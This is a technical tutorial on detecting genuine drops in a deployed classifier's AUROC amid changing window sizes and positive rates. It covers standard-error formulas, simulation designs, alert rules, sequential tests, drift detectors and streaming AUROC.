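# Detecting a real fall in a deployed classifier's AUROC when sample sizes and positive rates change

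## What AUROC measures and how far a small sample can move it

Hospitals, banks and insurers use classifiers that score each case, with a higher score meaning that some event, such as a death, a default or a fraud, is more likely. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores rank cases in which the event occurred (positives) above cases in which it did not (negatives). An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance. Teams usually measure a baseline AUROC before deployment, then measure AUROC again every month or quarter on the latest batch of cases with known outcomes, called a window.

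Suppose a hospital's classifier has a baseline AUROC of 0.80. In the March window, its AUROC is again 0.80, measured on 2,000 cases, 200 of them positive. In the June window, it is 0.74, measured on 500 cases, 10 of them positive. The positive rate, the share of cases that are positive, has dropped from 10% to 2%. If the hospital uses a fixed floor, such as "alert if the estimate is below 0.75", the June estimate triggers an alert. But the classifier may not have got worse. A real fall is a drop in the true AUROC, the value that an unlimited sample from the current population would give, and an estimate based on 10 positives can be far from the true value.

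### Counting pairs

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Signal-detection theorists had proved this before Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained it to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. The estimate is an average over every pairing of a positive and a negative in the window, where a pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two scores tie and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this average the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring every score (if all are above zero) does not change it.

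Suppose a sample has two positives, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four negatives, with scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes eight pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.9 outranks all four negatives, which gives 4 points. The positive at 0.4 ranks below the negative at 0.6, ties with the one at 0.4 and outranks the other two, which gives 2.5 points because a tie counts as half. The total is 6.5 out of 8, an AUROC of 0.81.

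Raising only the lower-scoring positive from 0.4 to 0.7 increases AUROC from 0.81 to 1. Lowering only the highest-scoring negative from 0.6 to 0.35 increases it from 0.81 to 0.94. The positive has more effect because it takes part in four of the eight pairs, while the negative takes part in only two. In general, each positive carries a weight of one divided by the number of positives, so AUROC can change sharply when a window has few positives.

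### Why the positive rate drops out

Replacing each of the four negatives with ten copies gives a window of 2 positives and 40 negatives, which lowers the positive rate from 33% to about 5%. The positives now earn 65 points from 80 pairs, so AUROC is still 0.81. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive, falls. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags one positive and one negative in the original window, a precision of one half. After the copying it flags one positive and ten negatives, a precision of one eleventh.

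Copying works because it leaves the distribution of scores among the negatives unchanged. More generally, the true AUROC does not depend on the positive rate **as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same**. Most disputes about AUROC and rare events are about whether this invariance condition holds.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations to test whether AUROC changes with the positive rate. They drew scores for negatives from a normal distribution centred on 0 and scores for positives from one centred on 0.5, 1 or 1.5, to simulate a poor, a middling and a good classifier. Each dataset had 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, and they repeated every combination 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three positive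 rates, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which many practitioners prefer when positives are rare, changed drastically.

They also broke the condition on purpose. For a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target, they added negatives that scored below every positive, and AUROC rose. Similarly, adding four negatives with a score of 0.05 to the six-case example raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91, though the classifier ranks the original six cases as before.

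The condition can also fail without anyone adding easy cases. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study of medical risk models, held the strength of the predictors fixed and changed only the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk. The best attainable AUROC was 0.80 at a 10% event rate, and between 0.77 and 0.83 at rates of 3% and 30%. Changing the intercept changes which patients become positives, which changes the spread of scores inside each class. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, makes the same point about mortgage models. The simulated shifts are modest for a three-fold change in the event rate, but a shift of 0.03 is half the size of the fall in the hospital example, so AUROC's invariance to the event rate is better treated as approximate.

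AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at any positive rate, so the common claim in machine learning that it is "optimistic" when positives are rare is wrong about its level. Richardson and colleagues trace the claim to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich that offered no numerical support. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) calls the claim untrue, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. But a monitoring team must also deal with the scatter of estimates around that level, which depends heavily on the number of positives.

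### The standard error, term by term

The standard error is the typical distance between a window's estimate and the true AUROC. Write A for the true AUROC, p for the number of positives and n for the number of negatives. Hanley and McNeil give

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (p-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{pn}$$

The estimate is an average over pn pairs, each with variance A(1−A). If the pairs were independent, the first term divided by pn would be the estimate's full variance, but pairs that share a case are correlated. Each pair shares its negative with p−1 other pairs and its positive with n−1 others, and these counts multiply the second and third terms.

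Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both outrank the same negative. If the two comparisons were independent, that probability would be A². Q₁ exceeds A² because some negatives have high scores that any positive is less likely to outrank. Q₂ is the probability that one positive outranks two randomly chosen negatives, and it exceeds A² because some positives have low scores and rank below many negatives.

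Both quantities depend on the shape of the score distributions. Hanley and McNeil propose a shortcut based on negative-exponential distributions, under which A alone determines them:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For A = 0.80 this gives Q₁ = 0.667 and Q₂ = 0.711, which exceed A² = 0.64 by 0.027 and 0.071. In the March window, with 200 positives and 1,800 negatives, the three terms of the numerator are 0.16, 5.3 and 127.9, so the last makes up almost all of the sum. Dividing the sum by 360,000 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.019.

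The table shows the same calculation for four windows, all with a true AUROC of 0.80. The last column gives the estimate's rough 95% range, 1.96 standard errors on either side. From here on, "large window" means the one in the first row and "small window" means the one in the last.

| Window | Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 0.27 / √positives | Range of most estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
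| 2,000 cases, 10% positive | 200 | 1,800 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 2,000 cases, 2% positive | 40 | 1,960 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 500 cases, 10% positive | 50 | 450 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 500 cases, 2% positive | 10 | 490 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.63 to 0.97 |

The fifth column gives an approximate standard error for when negatives are plentiful. The third term then dominates, and dividing it by pn gives about (Q₂ − A²)/p, which barely depends on the number of negatives. For a true AUROC of 0.80, Q₂ − A² is 0.071, so the standard error is about 0.27 divided by the square root of the number of positives. The constant is 0.29 for a true AUROC of 0.70 and 0.21 for 0.90.

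This is why a drop in volume and a proportional drop in the positive rate raise the standard error by about the same amount. Cutting the large window to a quarter of its 2,000 cases leaves 50 positives and doubles the standard error to 0.039. Keeping all 2,000 cases but cutting the positive rate to a quarter, 2.5%, also leaves 50 positives and gives a standard error of 0.038. In June, the hospital's volume and positive rate both fell, and the positive rate fell by more than in this example.

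Evidence from medical records supports this. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) simulated outcomes at event rates of roughly 0.5%, 0.9% and 1.8%, with training sets of 5,000 to a million cases. The bias and variability of AUROC depended on the size of the smaller class, not on the event rate itself. Bias was effectively zero once the data held about 1,800 events. That figure should not be applied to monitoring, because the study fitted a new model to each sample, while a deployed classifier is already fitted. Part of the bias and variability came from fitting up to 149 predictors to a handful of events. The finding that a tiny positive rate does no harm if there are enough positives does apply to monitoring.

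The loss can also be measured by the number of independent pairs that would give the same standard error as a window. Hanley and McNeil make this comparison for their own data, 109 brain scans that a single reader rated on a five-point scale, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a standard error of 0.032. The same calculation gives about 430 independent pairs for the large hospital window, which has 360,000 pairs in total, and about 22 for the small one, which has 4,900. With so few, the symmetric range in the table is doubtful. Hanley and McNeil found that estimates skew towards 0.5 when the expected number of wrongly ranked independent pairs is below about five, and for the small window that number is 4.5. Its low estimates can therefore be lower than the table suggests.

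### Other ways to get the standard error

Hanley and McNeil call the exponential shortcut slightly conservative for areas of 0.80 or more, meaning that it tends to overstate the standard error. With very few positives, the overstatement can be larger. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in both classes, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 0.687, and the small window's standard error is 0.069 instead of the shortcut's 0.085. Which figure is more accurate depends on how the positives' scores are spread, which the formula doesn't take into account.

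*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) describes a way to estimate the standard error from the data. The method computes the share of negatives that each positive outranks, and the share of positives that outrank each negative. The squared standard error is the variance of the positives' shares divided by p, plus the variance of the negatives' shares divided by n. In the six-case example, the positives' shares are 1 and 0.625 and the negatives' are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, which gives a standard error of 0.22. (The Hanley–McNeil formula happens to give 0.22 as well.) DeLong and colleagues designed the method to compare several tests on the same patients, where the estimates are correlated. Estimates from two monthly windows with different patients are not correlated, so the squared standard error of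 their difference is the sum of their squared standard errors.

The bootstrap estimates the standard error without a formula. It draws cases from the window at random, with replacement, until it has a new window of the same size, then computes AUROC. It repeats this many times, and the standard deviation of these AUROCs is the standard error. The *var.roc* function in pROC, a package for the statistics language R, offers both DeLong's method and the bootstrap, and can resample positives and negatives separately to keep their numbers fixed.

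None of these methods can be trusted fully in the small window. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, simulated 5,000 datasets for each of 100 set-ups to compare the methods of Hanley and McNeil, DeLong, and Bamber. On continuous scores, the three performed similarly above about 30 cases per class. Below that, all three tended to underestimate the real scatter. On coarse scales with four to eight grades, the Hanley–McNeil estimate was generally too large, which matters for hospitals that use point scores.

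Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, checked how often DeLong's nominal 95% interval contains the true AUROC. With half the cases positive and a true AUROC of about 0.76, this coverage was 95% at 2,000 cases and 90% at 20. With a true AUROC of about 0.92, coverage at 20 cases fell to 79%. They also point out that most methods treat the number of positives as fixed in advance, although in practice only the total number of cases is. Allowing for this barely changed their intervals at 2,000 cases and made coverage considerably worse at 20.

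### Three explanations of a lower estimate

In the hospital example, a reading of 0.74 in the large window would be 3.1 standard errors below 0.80. If the classifier had not changed, chance would produce a reading that low in about one window in a thousand. In the small window, the same reading is 0.7 standard errors below 0.80, and an unchanged classifier would produce one that low in about one month in four (one in five with the smaller standard error of 0.069). An alert on that small-window reading could easily be a false alarm, meaning an alert without a real fall.

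Sampling noise is therefore the first explanation to consider for the drop from 0.80 to 0.74, since a single patient can cause a drop that large. With 10 positives, replacing one who outranks 80% of the negatives with one who outranks 20% lowers AUROC by 0.06. The same replacement among 200 positives lowers it by 0.003.

A change in the population can also lower the true AUROC, and the estimate with it. For example, a new triage rule might send the obviously healthy patients elsewhere, so that the remaining negatives look more like positives. Removing the two lowest-scoring negatives from the six-case example lowers AUROC from 0.81 to 0.63, though no score has changed. At a steady 10% positive rate, the hospital's 500 cases would include about 50 positives, give or take 7, so chance can't plausibly explain the 10 it has. Either the mix of patients has changed or the outcomes of some positives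 have yet to arrive. It is still unclear whether the scores within each class moved too.

The last possibility is that the classifier now ranks patients of the same kind less well than before. A laboratory may have changed an assay, a software update may have corrupted an input field, or a new treatment may have altered who dies. The classifier then needs repair or retraining, whereas a changed population may require only a new baseline.

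The standard error only helps judge whether a fall could be noise. A real fall can come from a changed population or a worse classifier, and telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a comparison within groups of similar patients. A reading within the range of noise also doesn't rule out a real fall. If the true AUROC had dropped to 0.70, a reading of 0.74 in the small window would be ordinary, since it is less than half a standard error away. The hospital needs about 80 positives to bring the standard error down to 0.03, so that a fall of 0.06 equals two standard errors. At 10 positives a month, that takes eight months.

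## A simulation that separates a real fall from sampling noise

The hospital never observes its classifier's true AUROC, so it can't look up whether an alert was a false alarm. In a simulation, the hospital sets the true AUROC itself. It can hold that value fixed, vary only the sample sizes and positive rates of the windows, and count how often its alert rule gives a false alarm. It can then lower the true AUROC by a known amount and count how often the same rule detects the fall.

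### The recipe

Draw each negative's score from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each positive's score from N(d,1). The gap d controls how well the scores separate the classes. Subtract a random negative's score from a random positive's, and the difference has mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The positive outranks the negative whenever that difference is above zero, so

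$$\text{true AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) falls below x. A gap of 1.19 gives 0.80 and a gap of 0.95 gives 0.75. For any other target, d is √2 times the inverse of Φ at that target. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) contains a proof and uses the same recipe to build artificial test sets.

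The simulation has four arms:

- No change: d stays at 1.19 and every window is large (200 positives, 1,800 negatives).
- Small windows: d stays at 1.19, but every window is small (10 positives, 490 negatives).
- Real fall: d drops to 0.95 and the windows stay large.
- Both: d drops to 0.95 and the windows are small.

In the pseudocode below, one run is twelve monthly windows, and SE(A, p, n) is the Hanley–McNeil formula from the previous section.

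```
for each arm (d, p, n):
    repeat 10,000 times:
        for month = 1 to 12:
            neg = n draws from N(0,1)
            pos = p draws from N(d,1)
            R = sum of the ranks of pos among all p+n scores (lowest = 1)
            auroc = (R - p*(p+1)/2) / (p*n)
            floor_alert[month] = auroc < 0.75
            limit_alert[month] = auroc < 0.80 - 1.645*SE(0.80, p, n)
        store both sets of alerts
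```

The rank formula gives the same AUROC as counting pairs but is much faster, since a large window has 360,000 pairs. With 10,000 runs, the estimate of an alert rate near 5% is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point.

For each rule, the simulation records the share of windows with an alert, the share of years with at least one alert, and the month of the first alert. Every alert is a false alarm in the two arms with d at 1.19 and a detection in the other two, where the month of the first alert gives the detection delay.

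In practice a fall rarely starts on the first day of a window. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tested a drift score on 30-day windows. The score missed 27 of 479 windows when every window after the onset of the drift was supposed to trigger an alert. It missed none of 449 when the count started 30 days after the onset, because no window still contained images from before the drift. The simulation can reproduce a mixed window by drawing half of its positives with the old gap and half with the new one. That window's true AUROC is 0.775, and the standard-error limit in the pseudocode would raise an alert in about 37% of such windows if they are large.

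A published simulation resembles the small-window arm. In *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, Pinker (2018) drew positives from a normal distribution with mean 30 and negatives from one with mean 20, both with a standard deviation of 10. The means are therefore one standard deviation apart, which gives a true AUROC of 0.76. Pinker ran 100 samples of 1,000 cases at each positive rate. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.759 at a 50% positive rate to 0.755 at 2.5%, while its standard error grew from 0.001 to 0.005. These appear to be standard errors of averages over 100 samples, so the AUROC of a single sample would have a standard deviation ten times as large, about 0.05 at the 2.5% rate. This agrees with the formula's result for 25 positives.

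### A fixed floor against a standard-error limit

The two rules in the pseudocode differ only in their cut-off. The fixed floor is 0.75 for every window. The standard-error limit is 1.645 standard errors below the baseline AUROC, because a normally distributed estimate falls at least that far below its mean 5% of the time. This limit is 0.768 in large windows and 0.661 in small ones.

The table gives the share of windows in which each rule raises an alert, using the normal approximation and the Hanley–McNeil standard error.

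| Arm | True AUROC | Window | Fixed floor of 0.75 | Standard-error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | large | 0.5% | 5% |
| Small windows | 0.80 | small | 28% | 5% |
| Real fall | 0.75 | large | 50% | 81% |
| Both | 0.75 | small | 50% | 16% |

With the fixed floor, an unchanged classifier raises an alert in 0.5% of large windows and more than 25% of small ones. Cutting only the positive rate, from 10% to 2%, in a window of 2,000 cases raises the false-alarm rate to 12%. Cutting only the window size, from 2,000 to 500 cases, at a 10% positive rate raises it to 10%.

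The standard-error limit removes this artefact by keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% whatever the window. But the chance of detecting a fall to 0.75 drops from 81% to 16% as the window shrinks, and no choice of limit can restore it without causing more false alarms. In the last row, the fixed floor detects the fall 50% of the time, but its false-alarm rate is 28%. In a small window, the two rules are the same test with different cut-offs, and lowering the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.66 reduces both detections and false alarms.

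Only more positives can reduce missed falls without raising false alarms. For an 80% chance of catching a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 with 5% false alarms, a window needs about 190 positives, which is 19 months of the hospital's small windows. A single small window has an 80% chance of triggering an alert only if the true AUROC drops to about 0.58, not much better than chance.

A run of the pseudocode will not match the table exactly, because it draws normal scores, for which the Hanley–McNeil shortcut overstates the standard error by about a fifth. The fixed floor will therefore give false alarms in about 0.1% of large windows and 24% of small ones. The standard-error limit will give false alarms in about 3% of both, and will detect about 85% of falls in large windows and 12% in small ones. The contrast between large and small windows remains, but the standard-error limit is stricter than intended.

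The 5th percentile of the simulated AUROCs, with d set to 1.19 and a given number of positives and negatives, can replace the value from the formula. For the small window it is about 0.68. Unlike the normal approximation, the simulation accounts for the skew of small-window estimates towards 0.5.

Fixed floors are common in commercial tools. IBM's *Configuring quality evaluations* gives 80% as the default lower limit for AUROC. Users can also set a minimum sample size, which counts all records rather than just positives. The tool's sample credit-risk model has a minimum of 50 records. If a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.85 handles 50 records, 5 of them positive, the standard error is about 0.11 and the default floor gives a false alarm about a third of the time. IBM advises increasing the minimum sample size if AUROC varies erratically between evaluations, which helps as long as the positive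 rate does not fall at the same time.

Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, which stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, works in a similar way. It computes metrics on a baseline dataset and suggests a threshold for each. In the worked example in AWS's notebook *Amazon SageMaker Model Quality Monitor*, which uses about 200 baseline cases, the suggested limit for precision is 1.0, so any drop triggers a violation. The notebook recommends editing such limits by hand. The tool also reports a standard deviation for each metric if there are at least 200 samples. According to AWS's *Model quality metrics and Amazon CloudWatch monitoring*, it draws a random 80% of the data five times and takes the standard deviation of the results. If the draws are without replacement, this gives only about half the true standard error, because the five subsets share most of their cases, and a limit based on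 it would cause far too many false alarms.

### Twelve looks a year

The hospital checks every month, so a 5% false-alarm rate per window gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in twelve windows (1 − 0.95^12), provided the true AUROC stays at 0.80 and the windows contain different patients. The standard-error limit gives this 46% chance whether the windows are all large or all small. With the fixed floor, the chance is about 5% when all the windows are large and 98% when all are small.

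Even with a well-adjusted limit, most classifiers that trigger an alert over a year can therefore be unchanged. Suppose the true AUROC of one classifier in ten fell to 0.75 before the year started, and all the classifiers have small windows. The standard-error limit triggers at least one alert for 88% of the fallen classifiers and 46% of the unchanged ones. Because there are nine times as many unchanged classifiers, fewer than one in five of the classifiers with an alert has really fallen.

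The simplest remedy is a stricter limit. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole year at 5%, each window's rate must be about 0.43%, which puts the limit 2.63 standard errors below baseline. That limit is 0.749 in large windows and 0.577 in small ones. The hospital's fixed floor of 0.75 therefore suits the large window size and this reporting schedule, but not others. With the stricter limit, the monthly chance of catching a fall to 0.75 drops to 49% in large windows and 3% in small ones.

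Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that a monitor should limit the probability of any alert over a stated period in which nothing has changed, and then maximise the probability of an alert after a change. For a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions, they set control limits that allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. They simulated a sudden change after patient 500 and compared monitors under twelve scenarios, varying the size of the change, the patients it affected and the treatment it concerned.

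The ranking of the monitors varied by scenario. A monitor that ignored the effect of the model's predictions on treatment was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. The hospital's simulation would need an extra arm to include this effect, because a patient whose high score leads to treatment may never become a positive. Feng and colleagues monitored calibration and predictive values (how often a prediction of readmission, or of no readmission, is right) rather than AUROC. They describe AUROC as easy to interpret but slow to reveal a change.

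A stricter limit requires the team to fix the number of looks in advance, which sequential tests avoid. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a sequential test as a rule for raising alarms whose probability of *ever* raising a false one stays below a chosen level α, however long the monitoring lasts and whenever someone decides to stop. The monthly 5% limit doesn't meet this definition, because its chance of raising at least one false alarm approaches 100% as the years pass.

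One way to build such a test is "testing by betting", which *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies to deployed models. An imaginary gambler starts with a sum of money and repeatedly bets part of it that the model's error is above the tolerated level. If the error is within that level, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the starting sum by 20. Raising an alarm at that point keeps the lifetime false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If the error is too high, the money grows, and it grows faster when the stakes are well chosen.

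These tests work on an average loss per case, whereas AUROC is an average over pairs. For each positive, the hospital can instead use the share of a large, fixed set of baseline negatives that the positive outranks. That share lies between 0 and 1, and its mean is the true AUROC as long as new negatives still score as they did at baseline. The hospital could then update the test as each positive's outcome arrived, rather than at the end of the month. With 10 positives a month, evidence would still build up slowly.

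The detection delay also depends on the quantity being tested. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when there is evidence that the running risk, the average loss since monitoring began, exceeds the baseline by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance is useful because a fall of 0.005 may be real but too small to act on. But an average since the start dilutes late changes. If a loss rises by 0.05 after twelve good months and the tolerance is 0.025, the running average needs twelve bad months to reach the tolerance, even with no sampling noise.

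### Setting the limit correctly

The standard-error limit depends on the AUROC in the formula, the number of positives and the baseline, and a team can easily get any of these wrong.

The formula should use the baseline AUROC, not the window's own estimate. The Hanley–McNeil standard error is larger for a lower AUROC, so a low estimate would widen its own margin. Suppose a small window has an estimated AUROC of 0.65. With the baseline value of 0.80 in the formula, the standard error is 0.085 and the limit is 0.661, so the estimate triggers an alert. With 0.65 in the formula, the standard error is 0.095 and the limit is 0.643, so there is no alert.

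DeLong's method has a related weakness. It estimates the standard error from the window's individual scores, so the estimate is itself noisy when positives are few. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with the Hanley–McNeil formula on 40 sets of results from a program that ranks candidate drug molecules. The two methods agreed closely, but differed most on the sets with the fewest positives, 8 and 16. For a window of 10 positives, a formula or a simulation based on validation data is the safer choice.

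The simulation should use the window's actual number of positives. The open-source monitoring library NannyML instead estimates that number from the reference positive rate. NannyML's *Calculating Sampling Error* describes a band of three standard errors on either side of each estimate, based on reference data and, from the current window, only its size. For AUROC, Nuyttens and Bialek's *Source code for nannyml.sampling_error.binary_classification* computes the share of negatives that each reference positive outranks, then divides the standard deviation of these shares by the square root of the product of the window's size and the reference positive rate.

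With a reference rate of 10%, the code would use 50 positives for the hospital's small window instead of the actual 10, giving a standard error of 0.038 instead of 0.085. The band would then extend 0.113 on each side of 0.80, and about 9% of small windows from an unchanged classifier would have estimates below it, compared with 0.1% with the correct standard error. A test that shrank the windows without changing the positive rate would miss this error, because the formula handles window size correctly. Using the actual number of positives corrects it.

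A rule for minimum window size has the same problem if it assumes a reference positive rate. An older version of NannyML's *Minimum chunk size* recommends windows large enough that sampling alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation below 0.02. With a true AUROC of 0.80, this takes about 180 positives. That is 1,800 cases at a 10% positive rate but 8,900 at 2%, so a window size that met the target at validation would be too small after the hospital's positive rate dropped.

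The baseline is also an estimate, with a standard error of 0.019 if the hospital measured it on a validation set the size of a large window. Suppose validation gave 0.80 when the true AUROC was 0.78. The limit of 0.768 would then produce alerts in about 28% of large windows, even if nothing had changed since validation. The usual correction is to take the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. This gives a standard error of 0.027 for the difference between the baseline and a large window, and lowers the limit to 0.755. The chance of catching a real fall of 0.05 then drops from 81% to about 57%. The correction hardly matters for small windows, because their own standard error is much larger.

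### Replaying past windows with a constant classifier

A team that has time for only one arm should run the one with small windows and a constant d. Because d is constant, every alert in that arm is false, even though everything the team can observe about its data changes. The other two arms lack the conditions that make a rule tuned on stable windows fail. The fixed floor looks excellent in the no-change arm, where it gives one false alarm in 200 windows, and respectable in the real-fall arm, where it catches half of all falls each month.

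The team can make this arm realistic by replacing the invented window sizes with its own. It lists the number of positives and negatives in each past month, say for the last 24 months. For each month, it draws that many positive and negative scores from a classifier with a constant d, computes AUROC and applies its alert rule exactly as in production, including any minimum sample size. Repeating the whole history 10,000 times gives the distribution of alerts the team would have had if the classifier had never changed.

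For example, suppose the hospital had six large windows followed by six small ones. With the fixed floor, 86% of the replayed years contain at least one alert, and the average is 1.7 alerts a year. Nearly all the alerts fall in the second half of the year. A committee that saw this pattern on the real chart could easily read it as a decline.

To judge a real low reading against the replay, a team should compare its lowest estimate with the lowest estimate in each replayed history, rather than with a single window's estimate, because it picked out that reading after looking at every window. In about 81% of replays, at least one of the six small windows has an estimate of 0.74 or below, so the hospital's June figure would be no reason for concern. If only 1% of replays went as low as the real chart, an unchanged classifier would be a poor explanation.

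Real scores may not be normally distributed. *Resolving power* (2023), which uses the same two normal distributions to compare evaluation metrics, finds that the normal approximation usually gives intervals close to the simulated ones. It also notes that its guidance may not hold for other score distributions, and suggests building the simulation from a real model's risk scores instead. The hospital would draw positives and negatives separately, with replacement, from its validation set. The true AUROC in the simulation is then the validation AUROC, and there is no need to choose d. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* likewise uses its reference set to estimate the usual fluctuation of AUROC before judging later windows.

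The replay assumes that the score distribution within each class has not changed. If the small windows also contain harder patients, the constant classifier is the wrong comparison.

### False alarms in detectors that use no labels

Outcomes often arrive late. A hospital waits 30 days to learn about readmissions, and a lender may wait a year to learn about defaults. So many teams also monitor the inputs, comparing each day's cases with a reference sample and raising an alert when the two differ. This monitoring doesn't need positives, but it has the same problem with small samples.

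*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, July 2026) tested five drift detectors on a standard dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features such as age. In the runs without drift, Singh drew a batch of 50 to 500 cases from the reference data every day for 30 days, so every alarm was false. The table shows the number of days with an alarm, out of 30, averaged over five random seeds.

| Detector | 50 cases | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
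|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The population stability index, popular in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins, here ten, and sums (q − r) ln(q/r) over them, where r is a bin's share of the reference sample and q its share of the new batch. Singh used the customary alarm threshold of 0.2 for every batch size, so, like the fixed floor, it doesn't adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. That is 9/200, or 0.045, for 200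 cases and 9/50, or 0.18, for 50 cases. With 50 cases, the average is so close to the threshold that at least one of 14 features will exceed it almost every day.

This approximation predicts far fewer alarms at 100 and 150 cases than Singh counted. Rare categories are a likely reason, since a nearly empty bin produces a very large logarithm.

Adversarial validation is closer still to the hospital's problem, because its alarm depends on an AUROC. It trains a classifier to tell the day's batch from the reference sample. If nothing has changed, the true AUROC is 0.5, and Singh raised an alarm at 0.6 or above. If 30% of each batch went into the test set, a common choice, a batch of 50 would supply 15 test cases and the standard error would be 0.075. Chance alone would then push the estimate past 0.6 on about 2.7 days out of 30, or 0.9 days with batches of 100. Singh counted 3.0 days with batches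 of 50 and 1.0 with batches of 100.

The other three detectors are statistical tests, whose thresholds already allow for sample size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the other two compare all the features at once. None of the three shows a clear trend with batch size. All raised alarms on fewer days than the 1.5 in 30 expected at a 5% false-alarm rate, perhaps because the batches came from the reference data itself.

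Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, greatly reduces false alarms but also reduces detection somewhat. However, the study's false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for all three tests and every batch size, which suggests that the correction never took effect. The stated corrected level of 0.007 is also wrong, because 0.05 divided by 14 features is 0.0036. Nor does a correction for features cover the 30 daily looks. Correcting for both would mean 420 tests and a level of about 0.0001. Two of the detectors estimated their p-values from 100 random reshufflings of the data, which is far too few to measure a probability that small.

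In the runs with drift, Singh gradually shifted the age feature over ten days, with 200 cases a day. When the shift reached 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days and the stability index on 84%. When it reached only 5 years, the rates were 30% and 40%, respectively. The maximum mean discrepancy had almost no false alarms, but it missed the drift at every size of shift.

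A correct drift alarm does not imply a fall in AUROC, since inputs and scores can shift without changing the ranking of cases. A team can still test its input detectors the same way it tests its AUROC rule, by drawing batches from the reference data that match its past daily sizes and counting the alarms. The test needs no outcomes, so the team can run it before the classifier goes live.

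## Data streams whose class ratio changes: AUROC in a sliding window

The hospital computes AUROC once a month, but card payments, network connections and sensor readings arrive continuously as a data stream. A team that waits for the end of the month may notice a fall millions of cases too late. In *Prequential AUC*, Brzezinski and Stefanowski (2017) studied a measure for such streams that they had introduced two years earlier. Prequential AUROC (the word blends "predictive" and "sequential") is the AUROC of the latest d labelled cases, recomputed whenever a new one arrives.

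Their setting is easier than the hospital's, because the true class of each case arrives right after the prediction. Their classifiers also train on each case after scoring it, so their AUROC can recover from a fall without anyone intervening.

### One update per case

The algorithm stores the window twice, once in order of arrival, to know which case to drop, and once in order of score. The score order sits in a red-black tree, a search tree that rebalances itself so that adding or removing a case takes only a few steps even in a long window. Brzezinski and Stefanowski's example has a window of six cases (not the six from the first section):

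| Arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | negative | negative | positive | positive | positive | negative |
| Score | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The algorithm goes through the scores from highest to lowest and counts the positives it has passed. At each negative, it adds the current count to a total. It passes the positives at 0.95 and 0.70, so the negative at 0.60 adds 2. The negative at 0.45 ties with a positive and adds 2.5, halfway between the counts before and after that positive. The negative at 0.20 adds 3. The total is 7.5, and dividing it by the 9 positive-negative pairs gives an AUROC of 0.833.

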